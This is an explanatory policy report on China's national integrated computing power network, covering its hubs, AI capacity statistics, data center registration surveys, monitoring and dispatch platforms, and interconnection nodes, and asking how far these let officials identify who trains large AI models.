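# China's national computing power network and what it tells the state about who trains AI models

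## What the network is, who runs it and what a register of model developers would need

China's national integrated computing power network (全国一体化算力网) is a state programme to link data centers across the country, so that a user in one region can run work on machines in another. It consists of large data centers in eight chosen regions, fast fiber-optic lines between them, and administrative platforms where officials track how much capacity exists and owners offer it for rent. The engineer Gao Wen said in Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026) that using computing power should be as convenient as using electricity.

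The network's stated aims are economic. Officials want fewer idle machines, and they want data centers that use a lot of electricity to be located where it is cheap. But an authority that registers machines, monitors them and brings customers to them also gathers information about who in China is training large AI models, on what hardware and at what scale. How much it can learn depends on details such as the units of measurement.

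### Computing power and its units

Computing power (算力, *suanli*, often called "compute" in English) is the capacity of chips to carry out calculations. The annex to a 2023 plan by six Chinese ministries and agencies, *算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划*, defines it as the ability of a data center's servers to process data and output results. The measure adds together three kinds of computing power. General-purpose computing runs on ordinary processors, supercomputing mostly serves science, and "intelligent" computing (智能算力) serves AI. AI capacity comes from accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend series that perform the same simple operation on thousands of numbers at once. A data center built mainly around accelerators is called an intelligent computing center.

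Computing power is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), and one operation is roughly one addition or multiplication. A petaflops, often just "P" in Chinese usage, is a quadrillion (10^15) operations a second. A thousand P make one EFLOPS (10^18). The ministries estimate that 1 EFLOPS is about the output of 500,000 mainstream server processors, or of two million laptops.

Every such figure also depends on how precisely the chip handles each number. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, a study of Chinese data centers for a research institute in Estonia, distinguishes three formats. FP64 is very precise and slow, FP32 is less precise and faster, and FP16, which uses 16 bits per number, is rough and fast, which suits AI. A modern accelerator performs many times more calculations a second at FP16 than at FP32, so the same data center can have two very different capacity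 figures. Chinese officials normally quote AI capacity at FP16.

All of these units measure speed. A training run has a size instead, the total number of calculations it takes, and the usual way to write that is FLOP without the "per second". During training, software feeds a huge quantity of text or images through the model and, after every batch, slightly corrects the billions of numbers (parameters) that make up the model. Suppose the whole run takes 10^25 FLOP. Suppose too that each accelerator has a top speed of 1 P at FP16, about that of Nvidia's H100, and achieves 40% of it in practice, since chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Then 10,000 accelerators need

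10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds,

or 29 days. A thousand of them would need most of a year, and a single one almost 800 years. With slower chips the developer needs more of them or more patience. The chips also have to exchange their corrections after every batch, so developers normally put them close together on very fast links. A big run therefore has a physical shape, thousands of accelerators busy together for weeks, and that is the reason to expect a count of machines to reveal anything about who trains models.

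### From regional hubs to "six networks"

According to Hanso, the idea of sending data inland for processing appeared in papers from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, in March 2020. In May 2021 the NDRC and three other bodies issued the plan for the national hubs. About 80% of the data centers in use at the time were in the biggest cities and the crowded regions around them, according to *“东数”真正“西算”还要过几关* (2023), an article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu (环球网). Land and electricity cost more there, while the west had wind, sun, cool air and space.

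The government launched the East Data, West Computing project (东数西算) on 17 February 2022, ordering work to start on eight national hub nodes and ten data center clusters inside them. Four hubs are around the main centers of demand: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Greater Bay Area around Guangdong and Hong Kong, and Chengdu-Chongqing. The other four are Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia. Hanso groups the project with earlier schemes that move water, electricity and gas across the country.

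AI got its own computing power target in October 2023, when the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates telecommunications, issued the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), the source of the definitions above. MIIT issued it jointly with the cyberspace regulator, the education and health authorities, the central bank and the commission that supervises state-owned companies. The plan called for more than 300 EFLOPS of total computing power by 2025, with 35% of it, or 105 EFLOPS, for AI. It also called for 50 intelligent computing centers by then, but Hanso counts 60 for 2023. Either construction ran well ahead of the plan or the two counts cover different things.

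Those 105 EFLOPS can't be compared directly with the 1,590 EFLOPS of AI capacity that officials reported for the end of 2025, because Hanso gives the 300 EFLOPS target at FP32 and the recent AI totals are at FP16. Construction has been very fast, but the fifteenfold difference between the two figures doesn't measure how fast, or show that China beat its target by that much.

Some less prominent parts of the 2023 plan matter more for oversight. The ministries proposed dispatch platforms at several levels (dispatch means sending a user's job to a particular computing center), a common system for identifying computing resources and authenticating identities, and a monitoring mechanism for the network. They also wanted better data collection for a national platform that MIIT already had. These were intentions in 2023, and the plan described them largely with the verbs "explore" and "promote".

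In December 2023 five authorities, including the NDRC, its new National Data Administration and MIIT, then issued implementation opinions that officials cite as document 1779. The document linked East Data, West Computing to the larger aim of a single national network. China was to have a preliminary version of this network by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023). By then the hubs were to supply most of the country's computing power and run on at least 80% green energy, according to South China Morning Post's *China aims to bring mega computing network online by next year*. MIIT later cited document 1779 as a basis for its 2025 plan to interconnect public computing resources, *算力互联互通行动计划*.

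The network then moved up into the 15th Five-Year Plan, the national plan for 2026 to 2030, which includes a commitment to strengthen monitoring and dispatch of computing power nationwide. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the plan's technology chapters, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China reads this part of the plan as a response to American export controls, because China cannot buy all the advanced chips it wants and has to get more out of those it has. That reading fits the emphasis on pooling and matching. It also suggests why the state would want to know which machines are idle, which it can find out without learning anything about who is using the rest.

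According to the newspaper feature *关键落子 筑牢高质量发展“压舱石”* (2026), the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, named computing power on 28 April 2026 as one of six kinds of infrastructure to expand, building on the Five-Year Plan's infrastructure chapter. The other five "networks" are water, power grids, next-generation communications, underground city pipes and logistics. China had never before put its biggest infrastructure projects under one programme, according to The Straits Times' *Six Networks* (2026). The NDRC expects 4 trillion yuan (589 billion dollars) of new direct investment in computing by 2030, its spokesperson Jiang Yi said in Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). Jiang added that computing relies mainly on investment by companies.

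MIIT's own five-year plan for the communications sector, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), published in September, sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of AI capacity in 2030. The ministry wants three tiers of facilities (hubs, regions, and small "edge" sites close to users), more use of Chinese chips, and clusters of 10,000, 100,000 or more accelerators. Under the earlier example's assumptions, a cluster of 100,000 would finish the 10^25 FLOP run in three days. The ministry also plans to further develop automated monitoring of computing power and the matching of supply to demand, and to finish linking up its national platform.

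### How much capacity there is

China had 2,185 EFLOPS of AI capacity at the end of June 2026, 177% more than a year earlier, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). The NDRC put the end-of-March figure at 1.882 million P, or 1,882 EFLOPS, in China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026). The National Data Administration's yearly report gives 1.59 million P (1,590 EFLOPS) for the end of 2025, as summarised in CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). MIIT uses the same number as the starting point of its sector plan, so the two sides of the government at least publish one series.

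Reported capacity has grown unevenly. A rise of 177% to 2,185 EFLOPS in the year to June 2026 implies about 790 EFLOPS in June 2025. Capacity then doubled in the second half of 2025 and grew by a further 37% in the first half of 2026. New machines may explain all of this growth, or officials may have counted some older machines for the first time. The totals alone don't show which. Reaching 9,800 EFLOPS by the end of 2030 would take growth of about 40% a year from here, much slower than the recent pace.

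The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), MIIT's research institute, published two totals for China's computing power in 2022 in its white paper *中国算力发展指数白皮书* (2023). Its count of data center facilities gave 180 EFLOPS of computing power of all kinds, while its count of the servers that manufacturers had shipped over six years gave 302. The gap is two-fifths of the larger figure, and some of that equipment was presumably in company server rooms, laboratories and other places outside the facility count. A register that starts from data centers would start without such equipment, though its share of the total may have changed a great deal since 2022.

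Investment figures have a similar problem. The NDRC's 4 trillion yuan for computing networks is more than the 3.8 trillion that MIIT expects for all information infrastructure over the same five years. MIIT's figure comes from telecom operators and larger internet companies, so the NDRC's must include spending by others.

National computing totals are useful for judging industrial policy but almost no help in finding a developer, because a single training run is such a small share of them. The 10,000 accelerators in the example amount to 10 EFLOPS, less than half of one percent of the national total of 2,185 EFLOPS. If all the AI chips in China could work on that one run at the same efficiency, they would finish it in a little over three hours.

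### Who runs what

No single agency runs the network. The NDRC plans and coordinates it. Li Chao, the commission's spokesperson, said in June 2026 that market forces would play the decisive role, while the commission would strengthen coordination and give policy guidance. The National Data Administration, which reports to the NDRC, does much of the coordination. The government inaugurated it in October 2023 to build data infrastructure and organise the sharing and use of data.

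MIIT deals with the same machines through its regulation of the telecom companies, which own the cables and many of the data centers. It has CAICT to count the machines, draft standards and publish indices. In *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* (2026), a report in the state-run Economic Information Daily (经济参考报), CAICT's chief engineer, He Baohong, said the focus of policy has moved from building facilities to whether the authorities can see and dispatch the resources, and whether companies use them.

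Provincial governments carry out much of the work. After the 2022 launch, each hub set up a leading group and a special construction team. Hanso notes that senior provincial officials head the leading groups in the Yangtze River Delta, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia. The 2023 action plan also encouraged local governments to write their own implementation plans, so practice can differ between provinces.

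China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom are state-controlled telecom companies, not regulators. They own the long-distance fiber and rent out computing power from their own data centers. China Mobile alone has contracted for more than 7 gigawatts of AI data centers, according to China Daily. The operators have the names of customers who rent from them because they bill those customers, but that doesn't establish whether they share the names with anyone else.

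China has two national platforms that are easily confused. The monitoring and dispatch platform belongs to the planning side of government, the NDRC and the National Data Administration. By August 2026 it was linked to roughly 70% of the country's AI capacity, according to Science and Technology Daily. The China Computing Power Platform belongs to MIIT and includes a "computing supermarket" where owners list capacity for rent. MIIT was referring to this platform when it announced at a conference in Langfang in September 2026 that China had achieved "integrated, coordinated monitoring" of computing power nationwide. The press reports on the two platforms contain nothing about data passing between them. Evidence of what one platform collects therefore doesn't show what the other collects, and an official with access to only one may lack the data held by the other.

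### Five questions for a register

To list everyone in China who is training a model above a certain size, an official in Beijing would need to know where the hardware for each run is, what it is, who uses it, how much they use, and for what. Even if a rule required companies to report this information, they might not comply, and officials might not use what they received.

A data center's location is the easiest fact to establish. A large data center needs land, a grid connection and fiber, so it is hard to hide from the local government that supplied them. Officials need the location to check anything else on site and to know whether a group of accelerators is close enough together to work as one machine.

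*What* means the type and number of accelerators and the links between them, which together limit how much computation a center can do in a given time. Five hundred of the accelerators in the earlier example would deliver about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a month, a twentieth of the run described there, so the official could rule out such a run finishing within the month at a center of that size. If the register gave only a figure in P, without the chip type, the limit calculated from it could be wrong by a large factor.

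With both answers, the official knows what a site could be used for but not who is using it, because the owner of the chips is often not the user. One AI company might rent all of a center's 10,000 accelerators for a month to train a model, two hundred firms might share them to run chatbots, or half might sit idle for lack of customers. The address and inventory would be the same in each case. Langfang, where MIIT held its conference, has 36 data centers that serve Huawei, JD.com and other companies, as well as users in Beijing, according to Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026). Even a complete inventory of those 36 data centers would only show an official who owns them.

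A developer might also start a run at one provider and continue it at another, or rent through a subsidiary. To add up the developer's total use, an official needs the same identifier for the customer in each provider's records. China's unified social credit code, the identification number that every registered organisation has, is suitable, but it helps only if providers record the actual user's code and pass it on. The problem nearly disappears when a large technology company builds a center and keeps it for its own models, because the owner is also the user. But many such companies also sell cloud services, sometimes from the same data halls.

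To estimate the size of a customer's training run, the official needs to know *how much* computing the customer used, which is the number of accelerators multiplied by the time they ran and the share of their full speed they achieved. If a building has several tenants, its average load doesn't show this, since 60% busy could mean one very large customer or a hundred small ones. The official needs usage for each customer, over weeks.

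The purpose of the computing is the hardest part to establish, because the same accelerators both train models and run finished ones for users. The official definition of an intelligent computing center covers model development, training and everyday use together. The amount of computing a customer uses doesn't settle the question either, because running models also takes a lot. In March 2026 China's AI services were processing more than 140 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, according to Science and Technology Daily. A common rule of thumb is two calculations per token for each parameter the model uses. With 40 billion parameters in use, which is a guess at a typical model, that comes to about 10^25 FLOP a day, roughly as much as the example training run. A large customer of a large center may therefore be running a popular app rather than training a model.

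China does keep one list based on AI models, which records generative AI services that have completed a filing procedure with the authorities. By the end of 2025, 748 services had done so, 446 of them that year, according to CCPIT, which cites National Data Administration figures. But one model can support many services, and a model that a company trains only for its own use need not appear on the list. An official could link an entry to accelerators in a Ningxia data center, for example, only if the data center's records also named the developer.

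## How facilities are registered and monitored

Companies register their data centers with the state by filling in a form. The procedure is easiest to follow in Shanghai, which publishes its instructions to companies. In early 2022 the city's Commission of Economy and Informatization (上海市经济和信息化委员会, 2022) passed on MIIT's request for a survey of data centers with more than 100 standard racks. Companies had to email a questionnaire and post a stamped paper copy by 16 February. District officials had to go through the industrial parks in their areas and list the data centers they found.

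The commission's January 2024 notice sets the same threshold and requires the same stamped paper. Both rounds covered data centers in use, under construction or planned through 2025, and small "edge" sites close to users. An official glossary on the Beijing government's website limits edge sites to 100 standard racks, so the threshold presumably applied only to the other kinds of data center.

MIIT moved the survey online for the 2024 round. The Shanghai commission's *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025), dated 6 January, told companies to enter each center above the threshold separately in the registration system of the China Computing Power Platform by 13 January. That gave them a week, which is enough time to copy figures from an existing inventory but hardly enough to compile one. CAICT has been building the platform with industry since 2017, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik's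 *中国算力平台：全国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (2026).

### What the 100-rack threshold catches

A standard rack is really a unit of power, 2.5 kilowatts, which suits a cabinet of ordinary servers. A hundred of them come to 250 kilowatts. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 accelerators draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, so a site at the threshold could run 24 such servers, or 192 accelerators. At 1 P each and 40% efficiency, the 10^25 FLOP training run from the earlier example would take

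10^25 ÷ (192 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 130 million seconds,

or a little over four years. Chips with twice the output per watt would still need two. No developer competing at the frontier would wait that long, so the threshold catches any single site that matters for training the largest models. It does so with a lot of room to spare: the 10,000 accelerators in the earlier example need nearly 13 megawatts, or about 5,100 standard racks.

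A site just under the threshold could deliver about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a month, a fiftieth of the example run. According to CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a study of the uses of AI data centers, a large base model needs a cluster of 10,000 accelerators with capacity in the EFLOPS range. Centers with some hundreds of P are sufficient for models of around ten billion parameters or fewer, and for adapting or running finished models. The 192 accelerators provide 192 P, so a company could train a small model, or retrain somebody else's large one, at a site that never had to register.

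A developer could try to stay out of the register by splitting a large training run among small sites, but this would take much more work than registering. Matching 10,000 accelerators in one place would take 52 of these sites, and they would have to exchange model updates over long-distance lines.

An honest mistake about the unit is more worrying. A cabinet in an AI data center draws far more than the 2.5 kilowatts of a standard rack. If a company had 99 cabinets with four H100 servers in each, and its staff counted cabinets instead of converting the power into standard racks, they would conclude that the site was just below the threshold. It would actually amount to about 1,600 standard racks and hold 3,168 accelerators, enough to finish the example run in three months. The notice gives the 2.5-kilowatt figure in brackets, so a careful reader will avoid this mistake.

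MIIT didn't choose the threshold with AI in mind. The Shanghai commission was already using it for a survey in February 2022, before the chatbot boom, and justified the survey by plans for greener data centers. The threshold works for identifying AI facilities because accelerators use so much electricity, but it also produces a register with far more sites than an official interested in frontier training would need. According to gmt8press' *By the end of 2025, China's intelligent computing power scale ranks second* (2026), the government's yearly digital report counted only 42 clusters with 10,000 accelerators at the end of 2025.

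### The joint survey of spring 2025

Three months after the online registration, Shanghai's companies had to report again, this time for a national survey ordered jointly by the NDRC, MIIT and the National Data Administration. The Shanghai commission's notice, *上海市经济和信息化委员会关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (2025), dated 17 April, gave telecom operators, owners of computing infrastructure and cloud companies until 22 April to describe their facilities as they stood at midnight on 31 March.

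The survey covered facilities built, under construction and planned. For each, the authorities asked for basic details, investment, computing capacity, designed energy efficiency and the share of green electricity. They also asked for the number of chips and the share made in China, and the number of standard racks and how many had equipment in them. The notice sets no minimum size, but it limits the survey to general-purpose and AI computing, which leaves out supercomputing centers.

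The chip count is the most valuable item for anyone interested in training runs, because dividing the reported capacity by it gives the average speed per chip. If a site reports 10,000 P from 10,000 chips, each chip delivers about 1 P, roughly the speed of an H100. If it reports the same capacity from 30,000 chips, the chips are much slower, which would be consistent with a high share of Chinese chips. For a site with a mix of chips, the calculation gives only an average across the different types. The notice doesn't mention the links between chips, but its list of contents is open-ended, so the form itself may have covered them.

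Learning about a large AI center while it is still being planned also gives officials time to find out who it is for before any chips arrive, if the company already knows.

The commission made each company answerable for its own figures, which the company could not normally change after filing. It also promised a mechanism to trace bad data and hold someone responsible, though the notice specifies no fine. The notice's sternest language forbids companies to leak or sell survey data and threatens serious punishment for those that do. Secrecy makes sense for a list of where a country keeps its scarcest chips, but it also prevents outside researchers from comparing the entries with what they know about particular sites.

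Companies had to submit this information as two stamped paper copies and a USB stick. The joint survey did not use MIIT's online register, which had been open to the same companies in January, and the notice does not explain why. Officials then had two sets of figures on Shanghai's data centers from the same winter and spring, one in a ministry database and the other in spreadsheets.

### From forms to automatic reporting

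A survey goes out of date quickly when capacity grows by 177% in a year. Even a perfect register from June 2025 would have been missing 64% of the country's AI capacity by June 2026, probably including the newest and largest clusters.

MIIT decided to have the data sent automatically. In January 2026, its general office issued a notice on "situational awareness" of computing power, a term borrowed from the military and network security. The aim was a single national ledger (一本账) of computing resources, according to the ministry's newspaper, 中国电子报 (2026). After earlier pilots, provinces and "key computing power companies" were to join in two batches, using the China Computing Power Platform. The ministry set a deadline of the end of 2026 for automated monitoring in all 31 provincial-level regions and at the key companies. It also wanted a procedure for checking data quality and better analysis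 of the results.

How much this adds to the surveys depends on what the machines report and how often. The summaries of the notice by the newspaper and China Central Television (2026) don't list the indicators. The interface document for the dispatch platform in the southeastern city of Xiamen (2025) specifies that computing centers send basic and business indicators daily. If MIIT's platform collects data as often, officials would notice a new cluster within days of its going live, whereas a yearly survey could miss it for months. But Xiamen's is a city platform for dispatching jobs, and MIIT may collect less data or collect it less often.

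The provinces connected much faster than planned. By August 2025, the first ten had linked their platforms to the national one (Zhu, 2025, *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform*, Yicai). They included Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Ningxia, but not Beijing, Guangdong, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia or Gansu, which are all in hub regions. The plan then was to connect 20 provinces by the end of 2025 and all 31 by 2028. The January notice moved the 2028 deadline up to the end of 2026, and at the Langfang conference in September, He Baohong of CAICT said that all 31 had joined. He told Xinhua that the country could now establish its base figures, see the overall situation and monitor operations.

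Finishing a national data system two years early is unusual. MIIT may have pushed very hard, or it may have accepted a less detailed connection than it first planned, such as one that reports provincial totals. The announcement is consistent with both explanations.

He Baohong spoke of provincial platforms, and the press reports from Langfang give no figure for the key companies, which were the other half of the January target. This omission matters because the companies most likely to train very large models own many of their accelerators. A province can link its platform to Beijing while a technology company's private cluster in that province sends nothing. MIIT still had until the end of the year to connect such companies.

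According to a figure given at the conference, the platform had accumulated "billions" of monitoring records (数十亿条), which gives a rough idea of how detailed the monitoring is. China's 2,185 EFLOPS correspond to about 2.2 million accelerators of 1 PFLOPS each, or more if they are slower. One reading per accelerator per minute would produce over three billion records a day and pass the platform's total within a few days, so it can't have been monitoring every chip in the country minute by minute for long. The total fits much better with daily or hourly figures for whole facilities, or with detailed readings from a small minority of sites.

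The conference figures also include more than 10,000 registered corporate users. These companies have accounts in the platform's marketplace, but that doesn't mean officials monitor what they compute.

The telecommunications newspaper 人民邮电报 (2026) says the data is meant to help officials put idle machines to work and improve the distribution of new ones, and that it also supports policymaking and industry regulation. Neither the newspaper nor Xinhua mentions a case in which the monitoring led officials to a particular developer.

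### Two platforms, two kinds of coverage

Unlike MIIT, which counts provinces, the planning side of government counts capacity. Its monitoring and dispatch platform runs at Pengcheng Laboratory, a state research institute in Shenzhen, where a screen displays data on computing resources in real time. In June 2026 the system covered the ten data center clusters in the eight hubs and some regions outside them, according to China Daily. In late August officials still called it a platform for "test and verification", according to *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026), a report from Yicai's Chinese edition, 第一财经.

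At the end of March the platform had connected 1.37 million P out of 1.88 million, or about 72%, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). By late August it had connected 1.45 million P. Officials didn't publish a national total for the same day, so the August share depends on which total is used. It is 66% based on the end-of-June total of 2,185 EFLOPS (2.185 million P) that MIIT's chief engineer, Zhong Zhihong, gave in a state television report on the Langfang conference (2026). An aggregator site's summary, *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS*, attributes a higher July total to the National Data Administration.

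| Connected to the monitoring and dispatch platform | National AI capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.37 million P (end of March 2026) | 1.88 million P (end of March) | about 72% |
| 1.45 million P (late August 2026) | 2.185 million P (end of June, MIIT) | about 66% |
| 1.45 million P (late August 2026) | 2.45 million P (July, attributed to the National Data Administration) | about 59% |

Coverage was falling in either case, and the "roughly 70%" that officials were still quoting in August was out of date. Between March and August the platform added 80,000 P, while the country added about 300,000 P by the end of June alone. The platform therefore gained roughly one P for every four that went into service, and some of that gain may have come from older machines that had only just been connected. The next big training runs will take place in new clusters, which the platform seems to pick up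 last.

The platform's coverage has gaps in the hubs as well as in remote places. CGTN reported that the hubs had more than 80% of national capacity in March, or over 1.5 million P. Even if every connected machine had been in a hub, the platform would have covered at most 91% of the capacity there. Some connected machines were elsewhere, so the real share was lower.

"Connected" can mean that someone has entered a site's capacity in a database, that the site's own software reports its status at regular intervals, or, in the strongest sense, that the platform can send jobs to run there. Press reports use the same few verbs for all of these. The August figure is for capacity "within the scope of monitoring", which suggests that officials can see it but doesn't imply that they can assign work to it. Similarly, "31 provinces" means that 31 provincial platforms exchange data with MIIT's, which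 leaves unclear how many of the machines in Guangdong are in Guangdong's platform.

This is why one ministry can announce complete coverage while another reports two-thirds, and both can be right. MIIT works through provincial authorities that already survey the data centers in their territory, and it can count a province as covered when its platform joins. The National Data Administration started with the hub clusters and has been expanding from there, so the natural measure of its progress is the capacity it has reached.

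Companies also join the network differently from how they take part in the surveys. In 2026 Shanghai's data bureau and communications administration invited suppliers of computing power to apply as partners for at least a year. Partners must connect their resources, report the type and scale, and provide a stable service to local users. In return they get customers, so the arrangement attracts companies with machines to rent out but offers very little to one that uses every accelerator it owns. A system that grew mainly through such invitations would find idle capacity easily but miss many busy private clusters.

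The same invitation shows that the two sides of government are less strictly divided locally. In it, the authorities behind the city's monitoring and dispatch platform and those behind a regional platform for interconnecting computing resources recruit suppliers together. A company in Shanghai may thus report to both through one application, even if the platforms in Beijing and Shenzhen exchange nothing.

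### How the figures can go wrong

Local officials have a reason to make their data centers look busier than they are. Under a 2024 plan for greener data centers, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, a city whose existing centers fill less than half of their racks should in principle get no new clusters or large projects. The plan also set a national target of 60% by the end of 2025. The official measure is the number of racks in use divided by the total, so a city at 48% can reach 51% by installing a few old servers, even if they don't compute anything. CAICT's 2025 study found large differences in how heavily AI centers are used, and singled out those that local governments or state investors had built. The motive therefore exists in the same places where local officials gather the numbers, but that isn't proof that any of them have padded the figures.

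The same machines can be counted more than once even if everyone reports honestly. Suppose a data center company owns a building, a cloud company rents a hall in it and installs 2,000 accelerators, and a regional platform lists those accelerators for rent. The authorities addressed their joint 2025 survey to both infrastructure owners and cloud companies, so both might report the 2,000 accelerators, and the platform's listing could add a third entry. MIIT had approved 17 regional interconnection nodes by mid-2026, and its construction plan has each node collect data on the computing resources in its region. Officials could spot the duplicates if every platform used the same compute identifier, a unique code, for each registered resource.

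Reported AI capacity doubled in the second half of 2025, from 788 to 1,590 EFLOPS. More provinces were due to join MIIT's platform in those months, so some of the growth could be old machines counted for the first time. Over the same six months, the number of standard racks in operation rose from nearly 10.9 million, in Zhu's report, to more than 13.73 million, according to CCPIT. The extra racks represent about 7 gigawatts. H100 servers with a combined output of 802 EFLOPS would draw around 1 gigawatt, and chips a third as efficient would draw around 3, so there was plenty of new space and power for the reported growth to be real. This doesn't rule out double counting, since the same owners report both the racks and the AI capacity.

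The two totals for the summer of 2026 are harder to reconcile. Capacity rose by about 5% a month between the end of March and the end of June, but going from 2.185 million P at the end of June to 2.45 million in July would mean a 12% rise in one month. A very large cluster or two may have opened, the National Data Administration may count things that MIIT leaves out, or the aggregator may have got the number wrong. The two sides published the same figure for the end of 2025, so a real difference now would mean that their counts have diverged since the ministry announced the single ledger.

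Official sources are fairly open about the gaps in the state's data on computing facilities. Xinhua's report announcing nationwide monitoring listed scattered facilities, unclear base figures and lagging monitoring among the difficulties that had led to the system. The report came nine years after CAICT started on the platform and more than four years after the Shanghai commission was collecting stamped questionnaires. The data-quality checks in the January notice also suggest that the ministry does not fully trust its figures.

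Energy inspectors provide a separate check, at least on whether a site exists. In Shanghai, 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026) ordered inspections of energy use at computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks, along with steelworks and refineries. Eight hundred racks draw 2 megawatts, enough for about 1,570 H100s, which could finish the 10^25 FLOP run in six months. The inspection threshold is therefore, by coincidence, closer than the threshold in MIIT's register to the size needed to train a frontier model. Inspectors who read the electricity meter can also tell whether a center that claims 10,000 accelerators uses close to the 13 megawatts expected for that number.

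### Who is behind an entry

The inspectors' list also shows that officials can't always tell from a register who uses a facility. The list, published by the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization as *上海市2026年度重点行业领域节能监察单位名单*, includes individual buildings, several of them belonging to the data center company GDS. One entry is for 上海珑睿信息科技有限公司 (Shanghai Longrui Information Technology), and only a note in brackets after the company's name identifies the site as Tencent's AI computing center for the Yangtze River Delta. If a database recorded legal names but not brands, a search for Tencent would miss it.

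From the surveys, an official can learn the location of such a site and most of the relevant facts about its hardware. The surveys cover capacity, the number of chips and the share made in China, but apparently not the links that connect the chips into a cluster. Location and hardware are the first two of the five questions, and for a country with a few dozen clusters of 10,000 accelerators, the answers are probably good, though sometimes months old.

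The entry contains little beyond that. It identifies the user only if the reporting company runs the machines for itself, as Tencent may. The share of racks with equipment in them doesn't show how heavily the chips are used, and live monitoring of whole buildings wouldn't distinguish one tenant's use from another's. The joint survey classified the purpose of the computing only as AI or general.

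## How capacity is listed and jobs are sent to it

Surveys and monitoring both start with a data center, but MIIT is also building a system that starts with a rental transaction. An owner lists capacity, a user requests some of it, and software finds a suitable machine and sends the job there. This is the first administrative step that involves a user. How much officials can learn from it depends on how many jobs go through the system, and published figures suggest that few do so far.

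### What counts as "public" computing power

MIIT issued its interconnection plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, in May 2025. The ministry's telecoms bureau gave three reasons for the plan in a newspaper article, *提升我国公共算力使用效率和服务水平* (2025): too many machines were idle, machines with different chips in different places didn't work together, and supply didn't match demand.

The ministry wanted a fairly complete set of standards, identifiers and rules in place by 2026, along with national, regional and industry platforms to apply them. By the same date, it wanted to connect the public computing resources of the country's leading computing companies and send jobs between different owners, chip types and regions. The goal for 2028 was for practically all of China's public computing power to be part of one "computing internet", in which software finds free capacity in real time.

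All of these goals concern "public" computing power (公共算力), a term that the plan uses throughout but never defines. It seems to mean capacity that an owner offers to outside customers, as in "public cloud". The plan covers everything from supercomputers to small edge sites, and it calls for companies to sell time on them by the hour to businesses and consumers. "Public" can't mean state-owned, since the leading companies are supposed to have some of this capacity.

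If that reading is right, a cluster that a company builds for its own models is outside the plan, and MIIT could meet its 2028 goal without connecting any of these clusters. The same hardware can also move in or out of the plan as its use changes. For example, a technology company with a cloud business might rent out a hall of accelerators in spring and give it to its own training team in summer.

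The plan's stated principle is that the market leads and the government promotes. It contains no penalty for companies that stay out.

### From registration to a user's request

On 6 February 2026, the ministry invited applications to build interconnection nodes under the plan, 李 (2026) reported in the business newspaper 证券日报. The structure, which officials call "1+M+N", has one national node that already existed, and no fixed number of regional nodes (M) or industry nodes (N). Each node is a set of software systems with an organisation to run it, so a province can have a node without building a new data center.

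The construction scheme, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案* (2026), divides the software into six systems:

| System | What it does | Who builds it at a regional node |
|---|---|---|
| Service center | Handles registration, trading, job dispatch and data distribution | Companies |
| Identifier management | Issues compute identifiers and looks them up | Local communications regulator |
| Resource aggregation | Connects providers' machines through a standard interface | Companies |
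| Computing selection | Searches for and recommends machines and network routes | Companies |
| Operational security monitoring | Collects data on resources, platforms, dispatch and applications | Local communications regulator |
| Security protection | Protects the node's network, data and applications | No builder named |

A provider first registers with the service center, which verifies it. The identifier system then assigns the provider's resource a compute identifier. Once the national node has recorded the resource, the regional node adds the identifier to its library, and the provider may offer the resource on the market. The provider also connects its machines to the aggregation system so that the node can track them.

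Companies that want to resell other people's capacity, or send jobs to it, register separately and obtain a qualification. They may be cloud companies, telecom carriers or the organisation that runs the node.

A user submits a request to the service center. The center searches the aggregation system for suitable machines and the selection system for network routes to them. The scheme describes this step only as far as the search results. The reseller is responsible for delivering the job and making sure it runs.

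The node collects four streams of monitoring data, from the machines' owners, the platforms, the dispatch services and the applications that run on top, and sends them all to the national node.

The identifier works rather like a web address, a comparison CAICT makes in *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), its study of AI computing services, where it proposes the name C-URL. Under the 2025 plan, the code describes a resource's owner, industry, location, type and specification. It does not identify the user, and hardly could, because it stays the same from one customer to the next.

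MIIT wants identifiers for virtual machines and software interfaces as well as physical computers, so an identifier doesn't necessarily stand for one machine, and counting identifiers wouldn't give the number of accelerators.

### Who keeps the records

Under the scheme, companies handle the market functions and the communications regulator (通信管理局) handles supervision. The regulator is MIIT's own branch in each province, whereas the provincial industry department answers to the provincial government. MIIT therefore controls the identifiers and the monitoring data without going through provincial leaders, who may want to make local data centers look good.

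Users' requests go to a service center run by companies. The regulator learns about a request only if the monitoring interface reports it, and the scheme describes the reported data as "business information" without listing the fields. Industry nodes have no identifier or monitoring system of their own. They connect to a regional node, where they come under local supervision.

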